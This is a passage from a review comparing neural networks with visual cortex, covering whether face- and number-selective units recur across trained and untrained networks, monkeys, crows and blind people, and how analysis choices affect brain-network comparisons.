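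In a follow-up, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) added the missing control, untrained networks. They counted two units as a match only if each was the other's closest match. The untrained networks had few matches, and larger ones did not consistently have more. Untrained networks can therefore represent the same pictures as similar without having matching units, as the averaging argument predicts.

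In trained vision models with up to 5 billion weights, the number of matches between networks grew in proportion to *Nᵅ*, where *N* is the number of units (whole channels in this study) and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. A network with ten times as many channels had three to five times as many matches, so the share of units that matched, already a minority, fell to between a third and a half of its previous value.

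Dravid and colleagues explain this pattern with a model in which features compete for a limited number of units. They rank features by how much each one helps to reduce the training error and assume that the benefit *wᵣ* of the feature with rank *r* falls as *r*^(−β), with β > 1. Each feature has an isolation score *sᵣ*, which is high if a single unit responds to that feature and little else. Training is assumed to maximise

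Σ*ᵣ* *wᵣ* log(1 + *sᵣ*), subject to Σ*ᵣ* *sᵣ* ≤ κ*N*

where κ sets the available isolation per unit. The best solution is

*sᵣ* = (*r*₀/*r*)^β − 1

up to a cut-off rank *r*₀, and zero beyond it. Useful features get units almost to themselves, and the rest share units in ways that differ between networks. The number of features isolated well enough to match grows as *N*^(1/β), so the measured exponents imply a β between about 1.4 and 2.

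If this model is right, separately trained networks should each develop face units whenever detecting faces helps enough with the training task. The same would be true of any equally useful category, so the recurrence of face units would reflect the training pictures and the task. The counts include matched units of every kind, so they do not show whether face units recur more reliably than units for wheels or windows.

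Prince and colleagues argue that a network that learns to match altered versions of the same photograph, without labels, comes to separate categories such as faces and scenes with no mechanism built for each one. Their network's face units stayed face-selective on new pictures, as did those in the trained networks studied by Janini and Cichy and by Dipani and Ratan Murty. Face-selective units therefore recur across starting weights, architectures and training tasks.

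However, these studies took their categories from brain research, which had already identified faces, bodies and scenes as special. To show that networks develop more units for those categories than for others, researchers would have to run the same search for units selective for other categories, such as clocks, shoes and dogs' heads, using pictures as uniform as those of faces. If they found as many stable units for clocks as for faces, the networks would be converging on visually distinctive groups of pictures, of which faces are one.

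### Shared axes in networks and brains

In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) directly compared the tuning of units and neurons. An axis is the direction in the space of possible responses that belongs to one unit, such as A or B in the earlier example. They report that axes were consistent between individuals, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brain systems and networks that process the same sense. If only the information in the whole population mattered, there would be no reason for different systems to share axes.

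Showing convergence on single units requires this kind of evidence, which goes further than agreement about distances. But it concerns axes in general, so it does not establish that any one of them represents faces.

Shared axes may simply result from rectification. Because rectification treats each unit separately, the way a layer divides its information among units affects what the next layer receives. If two units have totals of 1 and −1, rectification turns these into 1 and 0. If the layer had instead mixed the two signals as C and D do, the totals would be 0 and 1.41, and rectification would leave them unchanged. Some ways of dividing the information may therefore suit a task better than others, and separately trained networks could settle on the same ones.

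*Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* describes a test of this idea in which researchers trained networks to sort pictures into ten categories while pushing their units towards or away from the axes of a reference network. Khosla and colleagues also report that the preferred axes need fewer active neurons and less wiring, and generalise better under biologically realistic constraints. None of these advantages depends on an animal's social interest in faces.

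Rectification alone would not give random networks the same axes. When filter weights are drawn independently from the same normal distribution, a filter is equally likely to point in any direction, so each network gets different axes. This is consistent with how few matching units there are in untrained networks.

### Whether single cells represent a face category

The comparison with brains assumes that face cells respond to faces as a category. Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific* by recording in and around the face patches of macaques while the animals viewed hundreds of non-face objects.

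Vinken and colleagues found that face-selective cells responded to different non-face objects to different degrees, and that the pattern of these responses predicted how face-selective each cell was. The pattern also revealed aspects of the cells' tuning that their responses to faces did not. If a cell were a pure face detector, its responses to a teapot and a shoe would be equally low, apart from noise, and could not be used to predict how strongly it preferred faces.

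A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose each picture is a point *x* in a space of visual features, and a neuron's response is

*r* = *d*·*x* + *b*

where *d* is the direction the neuron prefers and *b* is a constant. Responses to enough varied objects are sufficient to estimate *d*. The neuron's preference for faces is then *d*·(*m*<sub>face</sub> − *m*<sub>object</sub>), where the *m* terms are the average positions of the two groups. A researcher can calculate it without having shown the neuron a face.

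Features from networks trained to recognise objects in general could explain the link between object and face responses in the recordings, but colour and simple shape could not. In this view, a face cell is a neuron whose preferred direction in feature space happens to point towards faces, and the usual rule that it must respond twice as strongly to faces as to other objects sets a cutoff on a continuum. The cells still carry a great deal of information about faces. But brains and networks may share the feature space, with "face-selective" being researchers' name for one region of it.

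The same test would be worth running on network units, but passing it would be weak evidence that they match the brain. A random unit also responds to a weighted sum of features, so its responses to objects should predict its preference for faces.

Studies of objects that look like faces suggest something similar. Sharma, Vinken and Livingstone (2023), in *When the whole is only the parts*, found that face cells respond selectively to pictures of these objects, but mostly because of the objects' parts rather than their face-like arrangement.

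Timing complicates the comparison. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes recordings in which face cells changed their tuning shortly after a picture appeared, apparently switching from detecting a face to telling faces apart. Faces reconstructed from later activity contained more detail about identity. A general code for objects might therefore describe the early part of a response better than the rest. Networks such as AlexNet give a single response to each picture, so they can match one stage at best.

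### Animals raised without faces

If any visual system of the right design can find the category of faces by itself, an animal should develop face-selective neurons without seeing faces. The results of the best-known test went against this prediction. In *Seeing faces is necessary for face-domain formation*, Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) compared three macaques raised by masked carers, without seeing faces, with normally raised macaques. According to Harvard Medical School's *Face Value*, the team scanned both groups at 200 days old.

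The deprived monkeys lacked face patches but had regions for other categories, and the map of the visual field across their visual cortex was normal, so the deprivation had not damaged vision in general. Gaze tracking showed that control monkeys looked preferentially at faces even before their face patches had formed, whereas the deprived monkeys did not. Arcaro and colleagues concluded that experience is needed for the "formation (or maintenance)" of these regions. Maintenance is a possibility because a weak selectivity present at birth could have faded from disuse.

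An earlier experiment gave a different result for behaviour. Yoichi Sugita kept infant monkeys from seeing faces for 6 to 24 months (*Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, 2008). When he first showed them pictures, they looked longer at human and monkey faces than at objects, and they could tell individuals of both species apart. After a month of seeing only one species' faces, they readily told apart only faces of that species.

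Features developed for objects could explain how the monkeys told faces apart, as in Xu and colleagues' face-deprived network. The looking preferences are harder to explain, since Sugita's monkeys preferred faces and the later group did not. Sugita's monkeys might have preferred faces because of a crude attraction to certain layouts of light and dark, which need not involve face-selective neurons in IT.

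Normal development does not settle the matter either. Livingstone, Vincent and colleagues (2017), in *Development of the macaque face-patch system*, scanned monkeys repeatedly from the age of one month to two years and found that selective responses to monkey faces emerged during that time. Heather Kosakowski's scans of awake human infants, described in the Vision Sciences Society's *The development of categorical object representations*, show regions selective for faces, places and bodies at two to nine months. Even a two-month-old, however, has already spent many hours looking at faces from close up.

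The strongest evidence that face selectivity can develop without seeing faces comes from people born blind. In *Visual Experience is not Necessary for the Development of Face Selectivity*, researchers scanned their brains while they felt 3D-printed faces and other objects. They found a robust preference for faces in the lateral fusiform gyrus, which also prefers faces in sighted people. The participants already knew faces by touch, so the result does not show that the category is innate.

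This brain area also responds when someone feels a face by touch, which challenges explanations based only on images. Neither the statistics of photographs nor a convolutional design can account for that response. A more likely reason is the area's connections to other parts of the brain, such as those that deal with social information. The networks in these studies have no comparable connections.

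None of these animals or people corresponds to an untrained network. The monkeys raised by masked carers had months of ordinary visual experience, so they are more like Xu and colleagues' network, which was trained on photographs without people.

### Number neurons without number training

Researchers cannot raise an animal without exposing it to numerosity, so they have looked for number neurons in animals that have never learned to judge number. In 2013, Viswanathan and Nieder recorded from two monkeys trained to judge the colour of dots, a task in which number was irrelevant. About one neuron in ten still had a preferred numerosity. Wagener and colleagues reported similar neurons in crows in 2018, in *Neurons in the Endbrain of Numerically Naive Crows Spontaneously Encode Visual Numerosity*.

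The evidence from crows makes the case for convergence stronger than evidence from monkeys alone. Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor more than 300 million years ago, and the bird endbrain lacks the layered cortex of mammals. Two quite different brains therefore produce neurons with similar tuning to number, and rewards for judging number did not create that tuning in either animal.

But the animals had seen groups of things all their lives, so they resemble an object-trained network more than a random one. The tests for selectivity are also similar to those for network units, and make it just as hard to rule out a slight dependence on area or density. If a peak in the response to number arises whenever a later stage combines rising and falling responses, number tuning should appear in almost any layered visual system. Crows, monkeys and networks would then have converged on it because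 it is easy to produce, whether or not it is useful.

Number-selective units are also less consistent across networks than face-selective units. Brandes and colleagues' networks could classify number with almost no number-selective units, and in Mistry and colleagues' network, most number-selective units lost or changed their preferred number when the network learned to identify number.

### Untrained networks as models of visual cortex

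Other studies compare whole layers with brain activity and find that random networks sometimes match it surprisingly well. Truzzi and Cusack (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of Visual Activity in the Brain*, compared two versions of AlexNet with human IT and concluded that architecture contributed more to the match than learned weights. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, emphasized learning more. They tested nine architectures on responses to 62 object pictures, and all nine predicted human IT well once the researchers had trained them and fitted their features to the brain data.

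Part of the disagreement depends on the stage of vision. *Neural responses in early, but not late, visual cortex are well predicted* found that sufficiently complex networks with random weights could predict activity well in early visual cortex but not in late visual cortex. Early areas respond mainly to local edges and contrast, which random filters also pick up. Face patches lie in late areas, where training matters more.

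In 2025, Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner made a stronger case for architecture. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, they compared dozens of very wide random networks with recordings from monkeys and humans. Convolutional networks came close to a classic trained network in matching the recordings if they reduced spatial detail from layer to layer while greatly increasing the number of channels. A readout fitted to the brain data can then weight a very large set of varied features. The finding shows that a random convolutional layer can provide features that predict brain responses, but not that single random units are tuned like neurons.

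*Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* reports networks with random weights that match the brain better than trained networks do. The researchers found these architectures with an evolutionary search that used brain data to favour brain-like designs. This may be a reasonable analogy for evolution, but it is hardly an example of brain-like responses arising by themselves.

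Some of the apparent success of untrained networks comes from the analysis. Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation*, re-examined his earlier finding that an untrained network resembled V1, the first visual area of the cortex, more closely than a trained one did. He had used representational similarity analysis, which checks whether pictures that produce similar patterns of activity in the brain also do so in the network.

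The trouble arises when every brain pattern contains a large component shared by all pictures. The pattern for picture *i* is then μ + *sᵢ*, where μ is the shared component and *sᵢ* is the part specific to that picture. If *sᵢ* and *sⱼ* are both small compared with μ, the two patterns correlate strongly, whatever the pictures show. The analysis then mostly measures how strongly V1 responds to each picture, which depends on contrast energy. The untrained network's similarities depended even more on response strength, which gave it the advantage.

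In a second dataset with eight people, the untrained network led by 0.116 with the common part left in, but trailed by 0.009 after the effect of response strength was removed. With the dataset's standard processing, the untrained network led in none of 28 versions of the analysis. When Leutenegger instead fitted weighted sums of the networks' responses to the brain activity, the trained network led in both datasets. But a baseline that used only local brightness and contrast predicted V1 better than any network, trained or untrained.
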